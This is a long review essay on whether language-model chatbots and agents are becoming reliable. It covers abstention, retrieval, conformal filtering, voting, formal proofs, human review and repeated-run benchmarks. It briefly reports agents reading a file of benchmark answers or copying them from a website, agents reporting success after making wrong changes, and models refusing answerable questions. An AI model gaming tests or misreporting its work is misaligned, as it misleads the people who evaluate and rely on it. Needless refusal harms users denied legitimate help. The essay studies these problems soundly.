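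Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten small models come to either answer a question or decline. Before a model wrote its first token, they compared the highest score of any token that begins an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", with the highest score of any other token. The higher of the two correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases. Each score is a sum of contributions from the model's parts, so the researchers could look for the parts that mattered by turning them up or down.

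In a typical model, about 5% of the parts drove the choice between answering and declining. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour declining act later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering that has built up. Moderately boosting the later parts cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 30% to 20%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to nearly 42%.

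A small program that read the activity of these parts did better than either setting. It cut wrongful refusals from 32% to 13% and made the right choice more often overall. The models therefore contained useful information about whether to answer that wasn't reflected in their replies. But Nguyen and colleagues tested only questions with no definite answer or with necessary information missing, so their finding doesn't show that a model contains similar information about when it is about to get an answerable question wrong, which is the more common worry in medicine or law.

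### What declining costs

A chatbot that declines too often is of little use. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. A model can be cautious with far fewer unnecessary refusals. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B declined 94% of the questions it should have and fewer than 4% of those it should have answered, though it got only 44% of the answerable questions right.

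Supporters of abstention reply that an unanswered question is not always a loss. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not count answering fewer questions as a failure unless the error rate is also reported. A chatbot can also give a vaguer answer that it has high confidence in. Kalai and colleagues suggest, for example, "Sometime in autumn" instead of an exact birthday.

Users may prefer confident answers. If the people who rate replies during training reward confidence, changing the benchmarks will not remove the incentive to guess, and a company whose chatbot often admits ignorance could lose customers to one whose chatbot rarely does. A possible reply is that users prefer confidence only when they don't notice the errors. A hospital that must deal with the consequences of wrong answers has more reason to pay for caution than someone settling a bet, and a stated threshold would let the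 same model serve both. This argument may hold for organisations that track errors, but it is less persuasive for people using a chatbot alone, who may never find out that an answer was wrong.

For high-stakes use, the most important objection is that a model must be able to detect when it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI replies that this can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, and the first-stage version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But complete ignorance is easier to detect than a common misconception learned in training, which a model may repeat with high confidence. Under the threshold rule, it would then answer. The rule also treats all errors alike and checks a reply only against the wording of the question, so it could miss errors like those in the car-wash and bromide cases.

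Stricter thresholds make this harder. When Terven and colleagues required 85% confidence on TriviaQA, the filter based on the model's own confidence let through two answers out of 2,000, both correct. The trained component let through answers to 21% of the questions, and 11% of those answers were wrong. That error rate meets the threshold but would be far too high for advice on drug doses.

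## The view that checks around the model can make it reliable

A system can be more reliable than the model inside it if something else catches the model's errors. If a model gets 1% of its answers wrong and a separate check catches 99% of those errors, only one answer in 10,000 is an error that gets through, so the system is 99.99% reliable. This works only if the check catches 99% of the errors that model actually makes, and a check that catches most kinds of error but misses the model's usual ones adds very little.

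Rabanser and colleagues hold a cautious version of this view. They think tools that assist a person don't need to be as reliable, because someone reviews the output. For unattended, high-stakes work, they think agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

These numbers are a judgement rather than a calculation. At that level, they argue, failures would be rare enough that their unpredictability would no longer matter. By the same reasoning, a less accurate agent might be acceptable if its owner knew which tasks it fails and those failures did little damage.

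They give three ways they could be wrong. Their measures of reliability involve some subjective choices, although they chose the measures before running any experiments. Accuracy might also rise so far that people tolerate the remaining errors, however unpredictable. And reliability could be improving quickly even if it lags behind accuracy. A straight line through their measurements reaches 100% in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. If each cut took two years, an agent that is 90% reliable would need four years to reach 99.9% and eight to reach 99.999%.

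### Retrieval with citations

The most familiar machine check is retrieval. A program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. The model can also cite the passage behind each statement so that readers can look it up.

Retrieval helps most with rare facts, because the model doesn't need to have memorised them. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for short biographies of little-known people and supplied each person's Wikipedia page. With the page, the small model Qwen3-4B did about as well as GPT-5.1.

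That experiment assumed a perfect search. In practice, a search can miss the right document or return an outdated one, and the model may not stick to what the search returns. *New sources of inaccuracy* points out that hallucinations persist with web search because the model still writes by predicting likely words. Retrieval therefore tends to raise accuracy but doesn't guarantee a particular level of it.

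A citation is also a weaker check than it looks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that had to answer from memory. Of 5,140 citations, 53% were correct, 45% named a real law that did not support the claim, and fewer than 2% named a law that does not exist. A program that only checked whether each law exists would have caught about 3% of the bad citations, and someone would have to read the laws to catch the rest. Letting the models look up the laws would probably have improved these figures, but a model can also misread a document it retrieves.

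### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering does offer a guaranteed level. The user picks a probability, such as 90%, and the method removes doubtful claims from each answer so that everything left is true with at least that probability. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to GPT-4 in five steps:

1. People collect sample questions of the kind the system will face. The model answers them and splits each answer into separate claims, and people label every claim true or false.
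2. A program scores each claim. The most promising method generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many support the claim.
3. For each sample answer, the program finds the lowest cutoff at which all the surviving claims are true.
4. It sorts these cutoffs and picks one high enough to have worked for the chosen share of the samples.
5. When a new question arrives, it drops every claim that scores below the cutoff, and the model merges the rest into an answer.

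Suppose there are 99 sample answers and the target is 90%. The program picks the 90th smallest of their cutoffs. A new question has its own unknown cutoff, which is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the other 99. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the one the program picked, so all the remaining claims are true with 90% probability. With n samples and a permitted error rate of α, the program takes position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This holds however good or bad the model and the scores are, though poor scores make the filter delete more true claims.

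On short biographies, the share of GPT-4's answers with no false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, while the filter removed about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose from 78% to 93%, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. But the filter can't correct false claims. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to work out three terms and add them, and it got one term wrong. The filter deleted the incorrect step, so the reader had to finish the sum.

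Labelling enough answers by hand to reach three to five nines would be very expensive, because the allowed error rate α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled answers. A target of 99.9% takes at least 999 answers, and 99.999% takes 99,999. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 per dataset, which supports a target of about 98% at most. Chen and colleagues found that at high targets the filter often returns an empty or uninformative answer, which the usual measure counts as true.

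The guarantee is an average over all questions. If four in five questions concern common drugs and the rest concern rare ones, a system can meet a 90% target with error-free answers to 98% of the questions about common drugs but only 58% of those about rare drugs. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the samples. Chen and colleagues found that it broke down when the questions changed or when distracting material was added. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which presents a related method for retrieval, warns that a shift in the questions requires new calibration and that a failed search undermines the evidence on which the method relies.

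Even a filter that removed every false claim would miss some dangerous answers, because it can't add a missing warning. It could keep "Bromide can replace chloride", which is true in some settings. The man who ate sodium bromide needed a warning that the answer may not have contained.

### Voting over small steps

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and take a vote on the answer. In Apple's tests, Claude failed at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting with gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, to solve it with 20 discs. The solution took 1,048,575 moves and had no mistakes.

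They gave every move to a fresh copy of the model. Each copy received the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

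1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of getting s steps right in a row is this number to the power s. For the 20-disc puzzle it gives:

| Lead needed (k) | All moves right if each reply is 99% accurate | If each reply is 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. At 99.9% accuracy per reply, that cuts the error rate per move from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. A lead of four would be enough for a task almost a thousand times longer.

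The system also threw away replies that were badly formatted or too long. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

This is good evidence that errors don't have to pile up over a long task, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer that a program could match exactly, and the model was nearly always right. Its errors were also close to independent. When the researchers ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times, although one step in the full run needed 18 rounds. A legal case or a diagnosis is seldom already divided into steps like these, and choosing the steps is often the hard part.

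### When errors are shared

Voting over repeated runs favors the answer a model gives most often. GPT-5 gave the correct answer, to drive to the car wash, in seven of ten runs. If its true rate is 70%, repeating the question until one answer leads by three votes would raise its accuracy to 93%. The same procedure would lower the accuracy of a model that is right only 40% of the time to 23%, and more votes would lower it further.

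Using several models to check each other's answers helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so better models may not be better at catching each other's mistakes.

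The Colombian law test shows how shared errors affect an actual vote. Manrique and colleagues found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. Still, on 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the correct answer, and the vote often failed to pick it.

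Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. It also underrates stronger models, since it can't give credit for right answers to questions it gets wrong.

Checks for consistency can fail in this way too. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a gate that blocked an answer if it changed between attempts, changed when the question was reworded, or had little overlap with the supplied text. The test included ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other, so the model should have declined to answer. On seven of them, GPT-4o, an older model, picked one source and stuck to it, and the gate let the answer through. When told to decline if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o declined all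 ten, but it also declined a tenth of the questions it could have answered. The test is tiny, but it shows why a consistent answer isn't necessarily true.

### Rules and formal proof

A program that follows fixed rules doesn't learn from text, so there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as a language model. *Generative AI can't shake its reliability problem* (Meyer, 2024) reports how the software company SAP used such a program to help a model write code in ABAP, the company's own programming language. A parser checked each token against ABAP's grammar and made the model replace any that broke the rules. SAP says that accuracy rose from about 80% to 99.8%. But a parser can guarantee only that code is well formed, not that it does what the programmer wanted.

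Other hybrids, of the kind Marcus favours, use the model to process language and a solver to do the reasoning. The airline alliance Oneworld uses such a system as a travel agent. If the model misreads the request, the solver will plan the wrong trip. Meyer also reports that these systems are relatively slow and handle ambiguous language less well, and that people have to write and maintain the rules.

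Formal proof, the method behind the Riemann result, is the strictest check, and it can also show that a program has a given property. Kleppmann (2025) says in *Prediction* that when models write such proofs, "It doesn’t matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because a checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs. The model's error rate then affects how long the work takes, but hardly changes whether an accepted proof is correct.

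A person still has to check the statement that the proof establishes, which in mathematics can be very short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days, and the theorem fits on one line.

For software, the statement to be proved is harder to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in work with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Such testing covers only the inputs it tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish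 that for every input under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers wrote into the code).

This guarantee is much stronger than any filter or vote can give, but it is narrow. A library that never crashed but always returned the wrong result could pass, unless one of its own assertions caught the error. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the chip and the operating system, so they hold only as far as the real ones behave like the model.

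Nobody can yet write most high-stakes advice, such as "this treatment is right for this patient", in a form that a computer can check. Parts of a treatment decision do follow rules, such as a maximum dose for a given weight, and a program can enforce those whatever the model writes. A person usually makes the final check on the rest.

### Whether people catch the errors

The economic consultancy Analysis Group (2026) describes a review by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey of research on how consumers deal with chatbots' false answers. The review separates three things that researchers often confuse: scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or needs checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision). If users doubt half of the wrong answers they see, check half of those, and recognise the error in 80% of the ones they check, they catch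 only 20% of the errors. So even if a survey found that most people distrust chatbots, those people might still miss most of the mistakes.

Having the correct information doesn't always protect people from a chatbot's errors. In two preregistered experiments with 295 and 242 participants, people chose a medicine after reading standard information and a chatbot's reply, which contained either more or less serious hallucinations. The more serious ones distorted people's understanding of a risk and left them less sure which source had told them what, especially when the chatbot invented an explanation of how something caused harm. When participants reasoned aloud, they also used more of the false material and examined it less critically. The participants were volunteers making an imaginary choice, and real patients might take more care or be more anxious for an answer.

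Readers also cannot judge whether an answer is correct by how well it seems to address the question. Manrique and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between an automatic score for relevance and one for correctness across 11,055 written answers about Colombian law. Even paid checkers make mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own data because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks.

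Looking things up helps if the sources are good. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) cites research in which searching improved people's decisions when the results were mostly accurate, but sometimes worsened them when the results repeated common misinformation. A chatbot's politeness may also help. In Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin's *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, people who took a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help were less susceptible to its false answers when it was polite.

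General warnings such as "chatbots can make mistakes" probably help less than warnings that appear only on doubtful answers. A label on every reply doesn't help readers separate right answers from wrong ones. They can check everything, which few have time for, or trust every answer a little less. But to show warnings only on doubtful answers, the model, or a check around it, has to identify them.

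Checking also takes time. If a letter takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes to check, a chatbot that drafts it in seconds saves about 50 minutes, but it saves nothing if the letter contains 30 citations that take two minutes each to look up. Reviewers also spend more time per error as models improve. At ten minutes a letter, a reviewer spends about 17 hours for each bad letter if 1% are bad, and about 167 hours if 0.1% are. A manager may reasonably decide to stop checking at that point, although 0.1% could still be too many if the letters are prescriptions. Reviewers who almost never find an error may also stop reading closely.

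Sometimes the work of checking and fixing AI output falls on the person who receives it. In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University published a survey about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with. These figures rest on memory and on recipients' guesses about what a colleague had made with AI. The survey also didn't compare workslop with the poor work people sent each other before chatbots, or measure the time senders saved. It is reasonable evidence that some people pass on output they haven't checked properly, but weak evidence about the net effect on working time.

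### Where the three views part

Marcus, the OpenAI researchers and Rabanser's group agree that today's chatbots make mistakes, but they disagree about whether errors are becoming rare. Marcus expects models to keep failing on unfamiliar questions, the OpenAI researchers think better scoring can remove most false answers, and Rabanser's group expects slow progress.

The OpenAI researchers' remedy depends most on models giving some signal when they are wrong. Conformal filters also need such a signal, as does a company that wants to send only doubtful cases to a person, but formal proof does not.

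The case for augmentation depends most on whether people catch the model's errors. If reviewers miss most serious mistakes, human review lowers the reliability a model needs by less than it seems to, and some assistants would need to be nearly as reliable as agents that work unattended.

Real use could provide better evidence than laboratory tests because it includes odd questions, hurried reviewers and local rules that tests leave out. If Marcus is right, chatbots should do well in drafting and brainstorming but keep disappointing where errors have serious consequences. If better training is enough, serious errors should become rarer with each generation of models, even where nobody reviews the output. If checks matter most, success should depend less on the model than on whether someone or something can easily tell that an answer is wrong.

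## How often models are wrong, and whether they succeed every time

Controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use, but they let researchers ask a model the same question many times and count the failures. Recent tests suggest that false answers are becoming rarer. Results differ on whether models are also becoming more dependable, partly because the tests measure dependability in different ways.

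### How often models state something false

A model's scores on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, also show how often it states something false. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, so it gets 22% of the questions wrong and declines the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and is no more accurate, so it gets at most 14% wrong. The same arithmetic gives about 41% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33% for Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, but the comparison is rough because the benchmark has changed since then. The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use.

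The two companies seem to have reduced their models' errors in different ways. When Claude Opus 4.5 didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 58% of the time and otherwise declined, compared with 69% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 still makes fewer errors overall because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon declines at least 18% of the questions, up from about 6% for Gemini 3 Pro, so much of Google's improvement comes from declining more often.

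### Twelve measures of reliability

A model that makes fewer errors can still make them at unpredictable moments. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on every task in two benchmarks, τ-bench, which simulates customer-service requests, and GAIA, whose questions often require browsing the web or reading files. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that failed or timed out, and with small changes to the agent's surroundings, such as reordered data fields. From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups.

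| Group | Measure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Succeeding on every run of a task, or failing on every run |
| | Mix of actions | Using the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Taking those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Using similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Staying accurate when tools fail |
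| | Environment | Staying accurate when data formats or tools change |
| | Prompt | Staying accurate when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence that matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | More confidence on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence near 100% on successes and near 0% on failures |
| Safety | Compliance | Keeping to the rules of the task |
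| | Harm | Failures that do little damage |

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, miscalculated outcome consistency. The formula was meant to compare the variation in a task's results with the maximum possible variation, but it treated the runs as a small sample from a larger population, which made the variation 25% too large when there were five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore scored below zero, and the program changed the score to zero. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses the (2p − 1)² score described earlier. Consistency scores quoted from the first version are too low; for example, an agent that succeeds on four runs out of five now scores 0.36 on that task instead of 0.

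The team also found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and that in many cases an agent went straight to a website with a copy of them. The final version blocks access to both.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the corrected results for 15 agents. Their accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. Their outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score about 0.87 for outcome consistency if it got the same result on all five runs for 80% of tasks, and on four of the five runs for the rest.

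Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on structured tasks and very small on open-ended ones. The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models, all clearly more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

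Eight of the 15 agents lost no accuracy when tools failed, but all 15 lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser's group thinks this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. The newest agents broke fewer rules, and the most common remaining violations were wrong charges and refunds.

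The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the group scores reliability. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency because it fails nearly every time, and agents that begin to succeed on new tasks look less consistent at first. Most agents are also close to the maximum score for coping with faults, so that part of the score has little room to rise. The results show that these agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next. They are weaker evidence that the range of tasks agents can do dependably is growing slowly, and they include no models from after the first half of 2026.

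### Easy questions asked sixteen times

In November 2026, researchers at Google published a test of much simpler skills, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It measures how often leading models fail at tasks most people can do in about a minute. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

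The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family test the same skill with different names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times without tools. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers correctly in all 16 tries at a family, four for each prompt.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 tries in a family right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
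| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% on the strict score, which is well below 96% to 98% but much higher than independent errors would produce. If every try had the same independent risk of failure, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right in only about 70% of families. Its chance of getting the same prompt right four times in a row is 97.5%, almost the same as its chance of getting it right once, so it nearly always gets a particular prompt right every time or wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries and half from prompts with mixed results.

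Kelly and colleagues found that it is hard to tell which questions a model will fail, which makes even a fixed set of failures hard to work around. When one of the 12 best models failed any prompt in a family of four similar ones, it usually failed just one and got the other three right every time. Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that the model would fail the others. However, different models tended to fail the same prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, so asking a second model would often not have helped.

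About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, as in the car-wash question. These causes are approximate because they were assigned by one of the language models being tested. A second model agreed in 84% of cases.

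The results overstate how often models fail at simple questions in general. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63%. AA-Omniscience doesn't penalize refusals, but every question here has an answer that a model should be able to find.

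Individual human raters working without tools answered the first prompt in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, below the single-try scores of all the top five models. The raters did not repeat the questions, so there is no human figure comparable to the strict score. Among the wider set of candidate prompts, people were best at vision and worst at mathematics and logic, while the reverse was true of models. When a question asked about an event that had never happened, three of four raters named a real treaty.

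The strict score has also risen quickly between versions, from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. By contrast, Rabanser's group found small gains, though its tasks were much longer.

### Business tasks repeated twenty times

Agents that act for a business have more ways to fail. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a simulated workplace with 507 tasks from shops, travel, car insurance and two companies' internal support desks. A program plays a customer or employee who gives some facts only when the agent asks. The agent must follow company policy and change the right records. Another program then inspects the database, and the attempt fails if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. Each model tried every task 20 times.

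Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Opus 5's accuracy was about nine points higher, but it completed nearly three times as many tasks without a single failure. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks every time, and on the rest it succeeded about 36% of the time on average. A company that could identify the reliable tasks in advance might automate those and give the others to people, though even 20 successes in a row don't guarantee the next one. The split would also depend on the type of work, since Opus 5's accuracy was 81% on retail tasks and 50% on hotel and travel bookings.

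In about 80% of failed attempts, averaged over 14 models, the agent didn't recover from a tool's error message or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In about 10%, the main problem was that the agent made a change that left the records in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. These wrong changes made up 28% of failures for o3-pro, an older model, but only 2% for Opus 5. This is weak evidence that newer models' failures are less severe, because a task left undone usually does less harm than a wrong change nobody notices.

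### Evidence that newer models repeat their successes

Other tests find much smaller drops. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 467 tasks that involve calling other programs, for example to renew an expired login and then fetch a reading. The team works at Postman, which makes tools for this kind of work. Each model tried every task five times. For the leading models, the share of tasks completed on all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower than the success rate on a single run. For GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, it was 26.3 points lower.

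Given five attempts at each task, the weakest models completed about 85% of the tasks at least once, and the strongest completed 92%. The share completed on all five attempts varied more, from 42% to 86%. The main advantage of a better model on these tasks is therefore that it succeeds more consistently.

Several differences could explain why results on Thinkingbox look so much worse. It counts 20 runs, and more runs mean more chances of a failure. Its simulated users can phrase their replies differently each time, while APIFlow-Bench uses programs that behave the same way on every run. Wan and colleagues also made sure that the agent could discover each of a task's requirements from its documentation or error messages. Real offices are probably more like Thinkingbox in these respects, although a company can often make a task more predictable before giving it to an agent.

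The UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares successive generations of models. For tasks that a model had solved in at least two separate attempts, it measures how often the model solved them. Newer models did so more often on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, cybersecurity and expert knowledge, but showed no clear gain on the sixth, HealthBench, which tests medical conversations.

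This only seems to contradict Rabanser's group because the two groups measure different things. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 60%. McFadyen and colleagues would record a large improvement, but the consistency score used by Rabanser's group would fall from 0.36 to 0.04, because the old model predictably failed and the new one's results are harder to predict. Someone who wants the task done would prefer the new model, but someone deciding which tasks to leave unattended might have found the old one easier to manage.

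The institute also defined success generously. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and the attempt counted as solved if any of them was right. In half of the main experiment's attempts, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. Like pass@k, this definition suits programming better than a patient's single question. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

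### Whether models know when they are wrong

Occasional failures would matter less if models gave warning of them. Princeton's tracker shows that one part of this, calibration, has improved noticeably in recent models. The most reliable agent scores 0.93 out of 1, which means its stated confidence differs from its real success rate by about seven percentage points on average.

Discrimination has not improved in the same way, and on some tasks it has become worse. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which completes 80% of its tasks, scores 0.54. A person who checked the fifth of that agent's work with the lowest confidence would find little more than a fifth of its failures,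 almost the same as if they checked a fifth chosen at random.

Agents also rarely stop when they are stuck. In APIFlow-Bench, they could ask for clarification or report that something was blocking them, but on the longest tasks they did so in only seven of 219 failed runs. That count excludes a group of tasks that no model could complete. In those tasks, the grading program checked steps that the instructions didn't mention, although a correct solution existed. Models stopped in only eight of 1,710 attempts at them and otherwise nearly always handed in a wrong answer.

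Some models express doubt in words. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the same models hedged when they were right, so the hedging may reflect general caution more than awareness of particular errors.

The institute's experiment gives indirect evidence that models do not always recognise their wrong answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 9 points when models got no feedback and by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was correct. A model that could recognise its wrong answers would have kept trying without feedback. Feedback made a smaller difference on one software benchmark and no clear difference on the other three. Where a model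 can run its own code and see the result, it may already have most of the feedback it needs.

These results are a problem for the OpenAI researchers' remedy, which works only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. Useful signals may exist inside a model without reaching its replies, as in the earlier work on small models, but the evidence from current agents can't show whether this is true of them.

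### Whether long tasks fail at a constant rate

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, and the model itself usually works several times faster. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

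chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours, but its success rate varies widely among tasks of roughly that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the curve therefore reflects differences between tasks, as with Opus 5 in Thinkingbox.

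One simple theory is that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of human work a task contains. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. For GPT-5, this predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above the 25 minutes METR reported. But the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the method. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) re-estimated the curve from the same kind of data and got a steeper slope for GPT-5, with β at 1.11 instead of the 0.81 implied by METR's two figures. The table shows what each version would imply if the 50% horizon stayed at 2 hours 17 minutes.

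| Success rate | METR's 2025 figures | Zhao's slope | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 minutes | 39 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 16 seconds | 12 seconds |

Of these figures, METR published only the 25 minutes. The lower rows extend the curves far beyond what the data can support, which is why METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Still, all three versions suggest that GPT-5 could reach 99.9% success only on extremely short tasks. That is the lowest success rate Rabanser's group would accept for unattended high-stakes work.

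METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has done. If so, the best models would reach a given higher success rate on a task a fixed time after they first complete it half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the delay would be about 17 months for 80% success and roughly three and a half to five years for 99%. More recent growth may be faster. Cotra, who works at METR, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12.

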